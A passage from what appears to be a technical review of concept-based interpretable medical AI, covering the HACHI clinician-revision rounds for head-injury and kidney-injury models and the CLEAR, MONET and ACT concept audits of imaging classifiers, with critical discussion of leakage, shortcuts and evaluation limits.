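| First set | Lists | Second set | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever smoked | 9 | Has ever smoked | 9 |
| Currently smokes | 6 | Has a history of falls | 6 |
| No mention of smoking | 4 | Has missed appointments | 5 |
| Has missed appointments | 1 | | |

The leading concept has a probability of 0.45 in both sets. In the first set, 19 of the 20 lists include some version of smoking, so the data clearly favour smoking and only the wording is uncertain. In the second, the lists differ in which fact about the patient they include. A developer who generated one list would see only "has ever smoked" in either case. A second run might replace it with "currently smokes" or "has a history of falls", and an exact comparison of the lists would count either replacement as the same amount of change.

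Semantic Jaccard similarity is meant to separate these cases by comparing phrase meanings. Feng and colleagues' matching rule instead uses the correlation between answers, so it also detects opposites, whose answers have a correlation near −1. This rule, like merging concepts by their CLIP scores, could treat "retired" and "frail" as one concept if most retired patients in the sample were also frail. An expert should therefore see the variants within each group and decide, for example, whether the difference between current and former smokers matters for the diagnosis.

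The shares measure only part of a vocabulary's instability. They come from one run with one language model, one set of prompts and one dataset, and the 20 lists come from nearby steps of that run. A concept could have a share of 0.9 because the data support it or because the language model proposed few alternatives in five passes. To find out which, a developer could start several runs from different lists and check whether the shares are similar.

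Variants also complicate corrections. Suppose a clinician finds that a patient marked as a non-smoker does smoke, and that fixing this would raise the predicted risk by 0.2 in each of the 19 smoking models in the first set. Fixing every variant would raise the average prediction by 0.19. If the clinician corrects only "has ever smoked", the average rises by 0.09, because the other ten smoking models still use the wrong answer. An interface would need to apply one correction to the whole group, but leave "currently smokes" unchanged for a patient who has quit.

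## HACHI: clinicians revising a model's concepts round by round

In HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), which Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) presented in January 2026, clinicians review a model's concepts between searches. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's concepts saw them only after the search had ended, too late to change the model. In each round of HACHI, a program searches hospital notes for five or ten yes/no concepts, a small team reviews the result, and the next search runs with changed instructions, data or rules. The researchers tried this on head injuries in children and on kidney injury after surgery. They published the concepts and weights from every round, so readers can see what the clinicians caught and look for faults that remained.

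### The search, the seeds and the review page

HACHI follows BC-LLM's search, in which a language model turns key phrases from the notes into yes/no questions and the program reconsiders one question at a time. For each candidate list, it fits a logistic regression with weights β that minimise

Σ (error for patient i) + λ Σ |β_j|,

where the second term pulls weak weights towards zero. It then computes the AUC on separate validation notes. If the best candidate beats the current concept, it takes the position, so HACHI ends with a single list instead of BC-LLM's probabilities. Feng and colleagues ran ten iterations and found no significant gain from more.

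Always taking the best of several candidates favours those that score well by chance. If ten candidates are no better than the current concept and chance moves each AUC by about 0.01, the highest-scoring one will look better by 0.015 on average, and HACHI will usually accept it.

Partly for this reason, the researchers run the search several times in parallel with different random seeds, and reviewers can compare the resulting models. A concept that appears in nearly every run has more support than one that appears once, and a clinician with limited time can start with the concepts that appear in only some runs. But all the runs use the same notes, prompts and language model. If the notes contain something they shouldn't, such as the result of a later test, every run will probably produce a concept based on it, and that flawed concept may be the most stable on the list.

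The team works from a web page that runs on a local computer. The page shows the concepts and their weights, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients whom the classifier misclassified, and the classifier's performance on held-out notes. Clinicians and data scientists discuss the results in a meeting, and the data scientists then turn the objections into new prompts or code. Four prompts control the key phrases, the first list of concepts, the replacement concepts and the annotations. The team can also remove patients, give some patients more weight, or change the rule for accepting a concept.

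HACHI's users can change only the top-level prompt, so a clinician can't simply reword one question and keep the other nine. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), members of the HACHI research team, discuss this limit in their retrospective, *More Than "Means to an End"*. They think direct editing of concept definitions may be important for more precise feedback.

### Four rounds on children's head injuries

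A CT scan can reveal a brain injury but exposes a child to radiation, so emergency doctors want to know which children can safely go without one. The HACHI team built a five-concept model to predict from emergency notes whether a child would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. The table shows what each round produced, with weights in brackets. The Glasgow Coma Scale is a standard score for alertness.

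| Round | Concepts that raised the predicted risk | Concepts that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), a brain bleed (1.74), a neurological event (1.58), a coma score (1.23), being seizure-free (1.10) | None |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), a normal coma score in a child of 2 or older (1.50), convulsions (1.04), a changed mental state (0.82) | Normal cranial nerves (−0.65) |
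| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), a history of mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07) | Intact memory (−0.53) |
| 4 | Unconsciousness (1.58), a changed mental state (0.73), a headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) | Normal gait (−0.22) |

The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but two of its five concepts were unusable. One was a brain bleed, which is a brain injury, and doctors find it with the scan that the model should help them decide whether to order. This information had leaked in through children transferred from other hospitals, who arrived with scan results in their notes. The other concept measured only what doctors write down, namely whether the note mentioned a coma score, so a normal score and an alarming one both got a "yes".

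The team removed the transferred children from the data, required concepts to describe the patient, and restarted the search. The AUC fell to 0.90, so choosing between the two models by AUC would have favored the earlier one, which had the leak.

Round 2 then gave a normal coma score a weight of +1.50, so a normal score raised the predicted risk of injury. How doctors record scores could also produce such a weight. Suppose they record a normal score only for 100 children who worry them, and 10 of those children have a brain injury. Of 900 other children with no recorded score, 27 have a brain injury. The rate is 10% in the recorded group and 3% in the other, which gives the concept a weight of about +1.3, even though a normal score is reassuring for any one child.

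The team responded with a rule about the signs of the weights. The language model now had to judge whether a proposed concept should raise or lower the risk, and the search used that judgement when choosing concepts. This keeps absurd weights out of the final model, but what counts as absurd depends on the language model's prior beliefs, so a real but surprising finding could fail the test. "Brain bleed" would pass easily, since a bleed is expected to raise the risk. If doctors' writing habits push a weight in the expected direction, the weight will still pass.

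The next problem, which could not be seen in the list, was that the model's AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other. The two campuses have different patients and care pathways. The team reweighted the training and validation data, which means multiplying each patient's error in the formula above by a weight w_i. If one campus supplied 900 children and the other 100, counting each child from the smaller group nine times would give the campuses equal influence. After the change, the AUC was still 0.93 at the first campus and had risen to 0.80 at the second, leaving a gap of 0.13.

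Sivaraman and colleagues describe this as a decision about fairness that no purely automated system would have made. That seems too strong, because a program could easily report AUC by hospital and adjust the weights. But someone still has to decide which groups to compare and, if raising accuracy at one hospital lowers it at the other, how much loss to accept.

Reweighting also changed what the model relied on. Loss of consciousness multiplied the odds of a brain injury by 77 in round 3, while the equivalent concept in round 4 multiplied them by about 5.

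The final list still has weaknesses. The language model answered "yes" to the head-trauma question for 95% of the children, although the prompts rule out questions with such uniform answers, and the question's weight of 0.08 barely affects a prediction. Feng and colleagues point to "normal gait" as a newer predictor, but a baby who can't walk yet probably gets the same "no" as an older child who staggers, or one whose gait nobody checked. With a weight of −0.22, a "no" makes the predicted odds about 25% higher than they would be with a recorded normal gait.

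### The comparison with PECARN

Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with PECARN, an established set of rules for children with head injuries. They also tested a list of concepts from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, as a stand-in for a clinical expert. They set each model's threshold to catch as close to 90% of the injuries as possible.

| Model | Share of injured children caught | Share of uninjured children cleared |
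|---|---|---|
| PECARN | 94.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenEvidence concepts | 91.3% | 64.2% |
| HACHI, round 1 | 90.6% | 48.1% |
| HACHI, round 2 | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| HACHI, round 3 | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| HACHI, round 4 | 90.6% | 80.7% |

Round 1 had an excellent AUC but cleared the fewest uninjured children. The leak may explain both. A mention of a brain bleed puts children with known scan results at the top of the ranking, which raises the AUC, but it doesn't help separate the harder cases near a threshold that catches nine in ten injured children.

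Out of 1,000 uninjured children, the final model would flag 193 and PECARN 444. Out of 1,000 injured children, though, the final model would miss 94 and PECARN 58. The missed injuries matter more because PECARN is meant to identify children at near zero risk of a clinically important brain injury. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, the protocol for a study at six hospitals, describes this purpose. PECARN has separate rules for children under two and those aged 2 to 18. HACHI was trained on a different outcome, diagnosis codes, which puts PECARN at a disadvantage in this comparison.

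The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for the share of uninjured children cleared runs from 54.5% to 88.3% for the final HACHI model, and from 0% to 61.3% for PECARN. The validation protocol specifies a sample size large enough to give very narrow intervals around the share of injuries caught, which is the kind of precision needed for a tool used to advise doctors against scanning a child.

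### Three rounds on kidney injury

In the second project, the team predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within a week of general surgery. An anaesthesiologist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists worked from the notes that anaesthetists write before an operation. Their dataset had 800 patients who developed the condition between January 2016 and March 2024 and 800 who did not. They set the number of concepts at ten because the Kheterpal model, the best-known readable tool for this task, uses 11 features.

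The first list, which included diabetes, swelling and a fast heartbeat, gave an AUC of 0.60. The clinical team noticed that it contained nothing about the operation, which often matters more than the patient's condition. HACHI's default prompts had limited the search to patient characteristics. The team widened all the prompts to cover surgical factors, asked for more specific concepts, and gave the language model examples the clinician had suggested, such as infection and the need for a blood transfusion. The new list included exploratory surgery of the abdomen, which raised the predicted risk, and minimally invasive surgery, which lowered it. The AUC rose to 0.70.

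After round 2, the team objected that some concepts were too vague. Two doctors could disagree about whether a patient has "a respiratory condition" or is having "high-risk" surgery, and Feng and colleagues want clinicians to answer these questions during a visit without a language model. For round 3, the team changed the prompts to require definitions with examples. High-risk surgery became "major or high-risk surgery", with major abdominal operations and an expected blood loss above 500 mL as examples. The team also extended the search to medications, and the AUC reached 0.73.

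The researchers then tested all three models on patients from April to December 2024.

| Model | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kheterpal | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30 concepts from OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The improvement in round 2 held up on later patients, but the one in round 3 did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that precise definitions improved performance by making the annotations less variable. The results on later patients give this little support, and even the results on earlier patients can't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the search for medications, since both changed at the same time. Medications ended up only as part of other concepts. For example, antihypertensive drugs count as a sign of high blood pressure. Precise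 wording could still be worthwhile without improving AUC if it makes doctors' answers more consistent. Testing that would require several doctors to score the same patients.

Feng and colleagues say the final concepts had construct validity, meaning they measured what they were supposed to, because they were clearly defined. Yet some concepts are broader than their names. The question about a fast heartbeat also accepts palpitations, which a patient can feel with a normal pulse. The question about chronic kidney disease accepts raised creatinine, a blood marker that can also rise for a few days during a short illness. "Obesity" includes being overweight. A doctor could answer all three questions consistently and still record something other than the named condition.

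Doctors would also need to treat the predicted percentages with care. Half the patients in the dataset had a kidney injury, far more than in ordinary practice. If the true rate were 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% from the uncorrected model would have a real risk of about 10%. This doesn't affect the AUC, but a hospital would have to adjust the model before showing anyone a percentage.

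### Which faults the list could show

| Where the fault showed | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| The wording of a concept | A coma score counted whether it was normal or not; "high-risk surgery" had no definition; "brain bleed" named a scan finding |
| A gap in the list | The kidney model had no surgical factors |
| A weight | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk |
| The patients behind the annotations | The brain bleeds came from scans at other hospitals |
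| Performance by site | The head-injury model did much worse at one campus |

A careful clinician could have found the vague wording and the missing surgery from the list of concepts alone. Finding the coma-score problem also required the model's weights. "Brain bleed" looks suspicious in the list, but to fix it the team had to learn which children it came from. Reading the concepts and weights would not have revealed the gap between hospitals.

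A weight with the wrong sign is easy to miss, even when reviewers can see the weights. In round 1 of the head-injury project, the model gave "seizure-free" a positive weight, which made the predicted odds of brain injury three times as high for children without seizures. The first kidney model gave "low hematocrit", a sign of anaemia, a weight of −1.01, which lowered the predicted risk, though doctors usually regard anaemia before surgery as a risk factor for kidney injury. The team's published feedback on that kidney round doesn't mention this, but the concept disappeared in the next round anyway.

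A reviewer should also trace "a history of mild brain injury", a concept from round 3 of the head-injury project, back to the notes. It could mean an injury from last year or the diagnosis the doctor had just made. Tools that showed when each note was written would help the reviewer tell which. Sivaraman and colleagues think the team might have caught the original leak earlier if the tools had shown everyone this information.

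Wrong annotations are harder to find, because the question itself can be good. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked with seven cancer research teams who used language models to extract facts from patients' notes. In 12 of 14 tasks, the clinicians had trouble turning their judgement into something the system could carry out. One clinician expected cancer stage to be easy, but it was among the hardest, because different doctors record different kinds of stage and a patient's stage changes over time. Another found two conflicting answers in one pathology report and knew at once to trust the diagnostics section over the clinical history.

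When a HACHI question is whether "the note mentions" heart failure, text that a doctor copied forward from an old note counts as much as findings from this morning's examination. Reviewers could notice this by checking individual answers on the review page, but only for the patients they look at.

The cancer study also supports having data scientists write the prompts, as HACHI does. Clinicians in that study could edit the instructions themselves, and several found the format confusing. One changed the main prompt and then discovered that the change had not carried over to the examples elsewhere in the specification. The drawback of HACHI's approach is that a doctor's objection reaches the search only through a data scientist.

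### How much did the clinicians add?

Each round starts a new search, so some of the improvement between rounds could have come from searching again. The concept lists change a great deal from one round to the next. Only loss of consciousness appears in all four head-injury models. If near-synonyms count as matches, rounds 3 and 4 share one of nine distinct concepts, a Jaccard similarity of 0.11. In the kidney project, rounds 2 and 3 share about five of 15, or 0.33, even though the team had asked mainly for clearer definitions and medications.

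Comparing the parallel seeds can help show whether the feedback changed the concepts. If two seeds within the same round differ as much as two successive rounds do, the feedback may have had little effect. If the seeds agree closely but the rounds differ, the feedback probably caused the change. The surgical concepts are the easiest to attribute to people, because the first prompts steered the search away from them and they appeared as soon as the instructions changed.

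In an extra version of round 1 of the head-injury project, the researchers didn't tell the language model which outcome it was predicting, so it could not simply list the textbook signs of brain injury. The search still recovered a few of PECARN's concepts, which suggests that the data also influenced which concepts it found.

The comparison with an expert is weaker because no expert took part. OpenEvidence produced its list in one go and could not see the notes or revise anything. A paediatric emergency doctor given the same hours and review page might have done much better. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) compares its fully automated system, SNOW, with features that clinicians themselves made, patient by patient. SNOW predicted the recurrence of prostate cancer within five years about as well as those features did.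 This counts against the idea that good predictions need a clinician in the loop. It is less informative about leaks, because they usually make predictions look better, as "brain bleed" did.

Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with HACHI's, give further reason for caution about what expert revision adds. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, clinicians refined the way a language model finds avoidable causes of long hospital stays. The final version used Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers later tried a generic prompt, it covered 26 of the 27 themes that the refined one had found. They concluded that the experts' work mainly improved how specific, well ranked and well supported the findings were.

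That study also shows how much an expert review depends on which experts take part. When six reviewers rated the same 18 factors on a five-point scale, any two of them gave the same rating only 31.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 72.6% of the time. They rated only factors that the language model had already found. The researchers invited them to report any it had missed, but nobody did, which Vossler and colleagues attribute to limited resources. The clinical team in the kidney project did notice a whole missing category, but it would be unwise to rely on reviewers to do so every time.

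Feng and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Both projects used past records from one academic medical centre, whose staff also formed the teams, and they say it is not yet known whether another team would reach similar concepts or accuracy. They call for tests on new patients before anyone uses the models in care. On annotation accuracy, they cite earlier work with GPT models and accept that another language model might do worse.

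To address concerns about other hospitals, the HACHI paper proposes that each hospital train its own model on its own patients, which HACHI makes practical. This is a sensible response to differences in patients and record-keeping, but it gives each hospital a new vocabulary to audit. Performance can also diverge considerably within one institution, as it did between the two campuses in the head-injury project.

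### What a round costs

The team spent about one to two hours per round reviewing and giving feedback, and three or four rounds were enough. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) puts the total at less than eight hours, for a process that often takes months. If these are meeting hours, a two-hour round takes a team of four up to eight person-hours. These hours also exclude the work of collecting the notes and rewriting the prompts and code. UCSF says the researchers plan to test the models in real clinical settings.

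In the study of hospital stays, experts spent under five hours per project refining the system and another 10 to 12 person-hours rating its output for patients they had set aside until the specifications were final. After every round, HACHI's review page shows the team how the model performed on held-out notes, so those notes can influence the next changes. The later kidney patients are therefore a cleaner test of accuracy. Checking the annotations in a similar way, by having doctors answer the ten kidney questions for 50 new patients, would take 500 answers from each doctor.

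## CLEAR and MONET: auditing chest X-ray and skin image classifiers through concepts

CLEAR, a model for chest X-rays, has 368,294 concepts, whereas HACHI's clinicians had at most ten to read in each round. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) took CLEAR's concepts from phrases in radiologists' reports instead of asking a language model what each disease looks like. Nobody can review that many phrases, so a program ranks them by how well they describe what a classifier has learned, and doctors read only the top few.

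### Concepts taken from radiology reports

CLEAR's image and text encoders were trained on 873,342 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. As with CLIP, training moves each X-ray's vector towards the vector of its own report and away from those of other reports.

To build the vocabulary, Ministral-8B, a small language model from Mistral AI, split the reports' conclusions into short observations such as "Tiny left pleural effusion" (a little fluid around the left lung) and "No signs of pneumonia". A program then deleted duplicates. The splitting removed most references to earlier scans. Wording such as "compared to" appears in 14.2% of the original conclusions but only 0.40% of the observations.

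After a referee objected that nobody had checked Ministral's output, the researchers ran several tests, which they describe in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. In one, they ran the extraction twice on 500 reports at temperature zero, and 491 reports gave identical observations both times. Copying a list from existing text seems much easier to repeat than writing one from class names, although this test kept the model, prompt and reports the same.

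Three radiologists also compared 50 observations with the reports they came from. They rated 97.3% as faithful and the rest as partly faithful, and found none that Ministral had invented. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%, or more than 20,000 observations in the full list. The ratings don't cover findings that Ministral left out.

An observation can match the report but describe something that a single X-ray can't show. Han and colleagues also built a CBM from selected observations, and the supplement to *CLEAR* lists 47 of them. Thirty of these describe a change, such as "Left lower lung atelectasis has worsened" (atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung). The radiologist who wrote that could compare the X-ray with an earlier one, but CLEAR scores only one image. The phrase "has grown since last year" in the invented skin model has the same problem. Removing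 "compared to" doesn't fix it, because "worsened" is also a comparison. CLEAR's score for such a phrase may mostly reflect how severe the collapse looks.

### How CLEAR ranks its phrases

For an X-ray x, CLEAR first computes the similarity s_j between the image and each observation j. A separate text model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, has already turned each observation into a vector e_j of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. CLEAR then describes the X-ray by the weighted sum

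v(x) = Σ s_j(x) e_j.

A linear classifier for a disease multiplies v(x) by a set of weights w. An observation's importance to that classifier is w · e_j, which is large when e_j, the vector representing the observation's meaning, points in the direction that raises the prediction.

Suppose the meaning vectors had only two numbers. "Widened mediastinum" (the middle of the chest, which holds the heart and large vessels) is (1, 0), "collapse at the left lung base" is (0, 1), and "collapsed lung with a shifted mediastinum" is (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray with similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to these phrases has v = (0.38, 0.64). If the classifier's weights are (0.5, 2), the three phrases have importances of 0.5, 2 and 1.9, so the classifier responds mainly to lung collapse. This ranking doesn't depend on the X-ray's similarities, so it describes the classifier in general and can't explain one patient's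 prediction.

The long list of phrases helps people interpret the classifier, but it also restricts the classifier very little. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, use the same design for CT scans and note that the concept step amounts to one fixed linear map of the image encoder's 768 numbers, followed by rescaling. As with long lists of random words, a linear classifier on top can recover nearly anything it could have learned from those 768 numbers directly.

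### Tracing a shortcut

Han and colleagues demonstrate the audit on "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a label for a widened heart and mediastinum. They trained a linear classifier on labels from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 500 patients from Stanford, where its AUC was only 0.727. CheXzero, an earlier X-ray model with no concept list, had an AUC of 0.896 when it compared each X-ray with the name of the condition, but only 0.728 after training on the Boston labels.

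The importance ranking suggested why, since most of the leading phrases described atelectasis (a collapsed lung) and only two described the mediastinum. The researchers then compared the training X-rays with and without the label, and the concepts that differed most were atelectasis and fluid around the lungs. These conditions often occurred with an enlarged mediastinum in the Boston data, so the classifier had learned to treat atelectasis as a sign of one.

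To fix this, they kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum and refitted the linear classifier, which raised the AUC to 0.784. They report that the leading phrases were now all about the mediastinum, but this had to happen because no other phrases were left to rank. The new classifier could still be using signs of lung collapse, since 49,167 phrases are far more than are needed to encode 768 numbers. The higher AUC is better evidence that the restriction helped, probably because it made patterns related to the mediastinum easier to learn. Repeating the experiment with 49,167 randomly chosen phrases would show how much the choice of phrases mattered. The new AUC is still well below the 0.896 that CheXzero reached without the Boston labels, so a developer might do better to distrust the labels.

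Such a ranking can miss errors that affect only one type of patient. For those errors, CLEAR uses a method from MONET, the earlier skin-image model. The method groups X-rays that look alike, finds the groups with the most errors, and compares their concept scores with those of similar groups with fewer errors. In the group with the most pneumonia errors, the concepts that stood out were interstitial patterns (fine, net-like shadows) and atelectasis in the lingula, a part of the left lung.

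A referee asked why the grouping relied on EfficientNetV2-S, a network trained on everyday photographs, instead of CLEAR's own vectors. Han and colleagues answered that an independent network doesn't share CLEAR's biases. That is a good reason, but a network trained on everyday photographs might group X-rays by exposure or framing more than by disease.

### What the referees doubted

The most sceptical referee considered CLEAR a small step beyond CheXzero and called its interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The researchers replied with the mediastinum experiment. The referee also pointed out that radiologists would still have to judge whether a concept came from a real finding or from a quirk of the dataset, such as a position marker.

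Han and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate the ten most important phrases for each of 13 labels. On average, the radiologists called 89.8% of the phrases diagnostically relevant and 10.2% valid but non-specific. They put none in the third category, "dataset artifact or shortcut".

That zero is less reassuring than it looks. Enlarged cardiomediastinum was the one label with a known shortcut, which was the classifier's use of atelectasis. The radiologists rated 80% of the phrases for this label as valid but non-specific. Atelectasis is a real finding, so it didn't seem to belong with position markers. The scale also had no category for things a single X-ray can't show, so a phrase about worsening collapse could count as fully relevant to atelectasis.

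The same referee objected to the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations". Han and colleagues changed the wording, agreeing that the scores reflect statistical similarity and don't show that a finding is present at some place in the image. In the second round, the referee still thought the advance was modest but praised the revision, and the journal accepted the paper.

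Another referee asked about the choice of text model, which had a large effect on performance. On 200 validation X-rays, the average AUC was 0.789 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral, 0.692 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.618 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Rewording the prompts, for example from "no atelectasis" to "absence of atelectasis", changed the chosen model's average by at most 0.03 on each of three other datasets. A developer who replaced the text model would therefore need to repeat the audit, even if the observations and image encoder stayed the same.

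### Results at other hospitals

Han and colleagues tested CLEAR on three datasets from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It had no labelled examples to work from, and compared each X-ray with a pair of phrases such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The table shows the average of the AUCs they list for each finding.

| Dataset | Findings | CLEAR | CheXzero | Findings where CLEAR did better |
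|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 21 | 0.782 | 0.750 | 12 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 55 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 35 |
| Indiana (United States) | 30 | 0.708 | 0.673 | 17 |

Most of the lead in Vietnam comes from one label, "no finding". CheXzero scored 0.139 on it, so it usually ranked healthy X-rays below diseased ones. The prompts may be the cause, since the negative prompt for "no finding" would be "no no finding". Without that label, the averages are 0.786 and 0.780. The leads in Spain and Indiana are spread over more findings. CheXzero was better at detecting an enlarged heart on all three datasets, with an AUC of 0.936 against 0.782 in Vietnam.

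The outputs of this kind of test are also unsuitable as probabilities, because nearly all of them fall between 0.45 and 0.53. CLEAR's concept bottleneck version, which trains on labels, was much better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.007 to 0.040 between predicted and observed rates.

### MONET and the red skin lesions

Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford published MONET in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks. Its image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. MONET can score an image on any phrase, but most of its tests used 48 concepts from SkinCon, a set of skin images that experts labelled.

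Two dermatologists confirmed that the images with the highest scores for erythema showed red skin. This check covered only the top-scoring images, so the comparison with SkinCon's expert labels is more useful. On 21 concepts with enough examples, MONET's average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both ordinary CLIP and a ResNet-50 network trained on the expert labels. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* more cautiously calls MONET "comparable" to such networks, and notes that they were trained on small labelled datasets.

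The researchers used these scores to audit ISIC, a collection of more than 70,000 close-up images of skin lesions. Orange stickers were more common in the benign images. Doctors had often used them on children, whose lesions are mostly harmless, so a classifier could learn that a sticker means "benign". This is a real example of the fault the ruler caused in the invented skin model.

Comparing images from two hospitals revealed a less obvious problem. Redder lesions were more often malignant in the images from Barcelona but more often benign in those from Vienna. A classifier trained on Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 on other images from Vienna and 0.707 on those from Barcelona. MONET's error audit identified groups of Barcelona images where the classifier made many mistakes. In one group, distinguished by concepts including "erythema" and "salmon", it called 55 of 74 malignant lesions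 benign.

The classifier trained on images from Barcelona and tested on images from Vienna made the opposite mistake. It called 103 of 197 benign lesions malignant in the group with the most errors, which "pinkish" and "erythema" helped to distinguish. Redness, unlike an orange sticker, is a legitimate feature for a dermatologist to consider, so a reviewer would have had no reason to remove it from a concept list, and the fault showed only when the researchers compared the hospitals.

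They also tested the error audit on faults they had planted. In each trial, all the malignant training images had a certain concept, such as a crust, and none of the benign ones did. The test images reversed this pattern, and the average AUC dropped from 0.779 to 0.458. Across 100 trials, the audit ranked the planted concept first for at least one high-error group 59% of the time, and among the top three 89% of the time.

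These rates should be compared with chance, because each trial had about 20 high-error groups and the planted concept had to appear for only one of them. Picking from 48 concepts at random for each group would have listed the planted concept first in about 34% of trials and among the top three in about 72%. MONET did better, but a developer who didn't know the planted concept would have had to sort through up to 60 suggestions to find it.

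### The same calcified arteries for twenty diagnoses

Wu, Han and colleagues extended CLEAR's method to CT scans in August 2026. They trained their system, ACT, on the scans and reports of 38,317 patients. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B extracted 376,194 observations from the reports, and F2LLM-v2-14B converted them into embeddings. They then trained linear classifiers to predict 221 diagnoses that doctors recorded during the same hospital visit as the scan. On 2,612 scans of the lung arteries, ACT's average AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for the earlier model CT-CLIP.

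Many of these diagnoses have no obvious sign on a chest scan, so the researchers wanted to know what the classifiers were using. They trained each classifier 20 times, averaged the importance of every observation, and ranked the observations for each diagnosis. Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 diagnoses, whereas the top observations should mostly differ if the classifiers relied on signs of the particular disease.

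One phrase, about calcium in the walls of the aorta and coronary arteries, ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Another, about widened bile ducts, ranked first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator. Calcium builds up in arteries with age, so the first phrase may reflect the patient's age. Wu and colleagues suggest that the others reflect acute illness or earlier treatment. Some classifiers passed the test, such as the one for bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), whose leading phrases all described that condition or something closely related.

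A high AUC didn't guarantee a sensible ranking. For 26 of the 71 classifiers with an AUC of at least 0.75, most of the top 25 phrases were about calcified or hardened arteries. The ranking doesn't prove that a classifier used calcium in any patient. Many phrases have similar vectors, so the top phrase represents a group of related ones. Wu and colleagues say that confirming a shortcut would require checking that the finding is present in the scan and then altering that finding.

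They also tried restricting the vocabulary, using rules from clinicians about which observations count as evidence for each diagnosis. The rules excluded drains, stents and other signs of treatment. For 135 of the 221 diagnoses, no observation qualified, so the method could not be used on those classifiers. For the other 86, the average AUC was 0.751 with the restricted vocabulary and 0.741 with the full one. Restriction raised the AUC for 55 diagnoses and lowered it for 31.

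Wu and colleagues conclude that a classifier can use different evidence without losing accuracy. But the typical restricted list had 1,744 observations, which is again enough to preserve all the information in the image encoder's 768 numbers, including any about age. The result for hypovolaemia (low blood volume) is more convincing because its list had only 56 observations, too few to preserve all that information, and the AUC still rose from 0.708 to 0.730.

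### Standard terms and lists designed with radiologists

A vocabulary drawn from reports covers whatever radiologists write down, in all their different wordings. A standard terminology is more orderly. When Wu and colleagues matched their observations to findings in RadLex, a dictionary of radiology terms, 20,307 phrases corresponded to 361 entries, or about 56 phrases per entry. An auditor could review 361 entries, but the matched phrases were only 5.4% of all the observations. The matching was deliberately strict, so RadLex covers more than that figure suggests. Still, a phrase often includes a location, a severity and a comparison that no single entry expresses.

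Nie, He and colleagues (2025) built ConceptCLIP, a model for many kinds of medical image. They trained it on 23 million sets, each containing an image, its text and the matching concepts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gives synonyms from many medical vocabularies the same identifier. SmartX Lab's *ConceptCLIP article published in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2026) presents ConceptCLIP as a way to give clinicians explanations they can check and challenge.

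With UMLS, "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" count as one concept, so comparing two vocabularies doesn't depend on a similarity cut-off. The identifiers stay the same when a developer changes the language model. However, a program has to link each phrase to an identifier and can choose the wrong one. In CAST, for example, a feature about normal bowel sounds has the code for abnormal ones. Phrases without a UMLS entry are lost, as is any detail that the entry doesn't express.

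The vocabulary of XpertXAI is narrower still, because its developers designed the concepts with radiologists. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compares it with XCBs, a CBM that finds its concepts without supervision, and with methods that explain an ordinary classifier after training. All the methods used an InceptionV3 image network on chest X-rays. When checked against radiologists' annotations, the existing methods often left out key signs of lung cancer. XpertXAI agreed more closely with the radiologists and predicted more accurately.

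Measuring agreement with radiologists favours a list that radiologists helped to design, so the higher accuracy is the more independent result. The expert evaluation also covered only lung cancer, although XpertXAI was trained on several diseases. XpertXAI's list won't change between runs, and a doctor can read all of it, but adding each new disease takes more of the experts' time.

Dermatologists chose 11 concepts for a CBM that used MONET's scores. With these concepts, its average AUC for melanoma was 0.892, almost the same as the 0.896 it reached with all 48 SkinCon concepts. For skin cancer in general, its average AUC was 0.805 with the 11 concepts and 0.854 with all 48. The 11 concepts closely follow the established signs of melanoma, and no comparable checklist exists for all skin cancers together.

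## Two experiments on whether people catch wrong concepts

Most evidence that correcting concept scores helps comes from simulations without a clinician, like the one by Koh and colleagues, and medical studies still rely on such simulations. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a program replaced every wrong score with the true value, which raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* simulates corrections in the same way for skin lesions. Real users have to find the wrong scores themselves and may change right ones by mistake.

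Bogani and colleagues tested what people actually do in two experiments with 705 participants.

### Emails and sparrows

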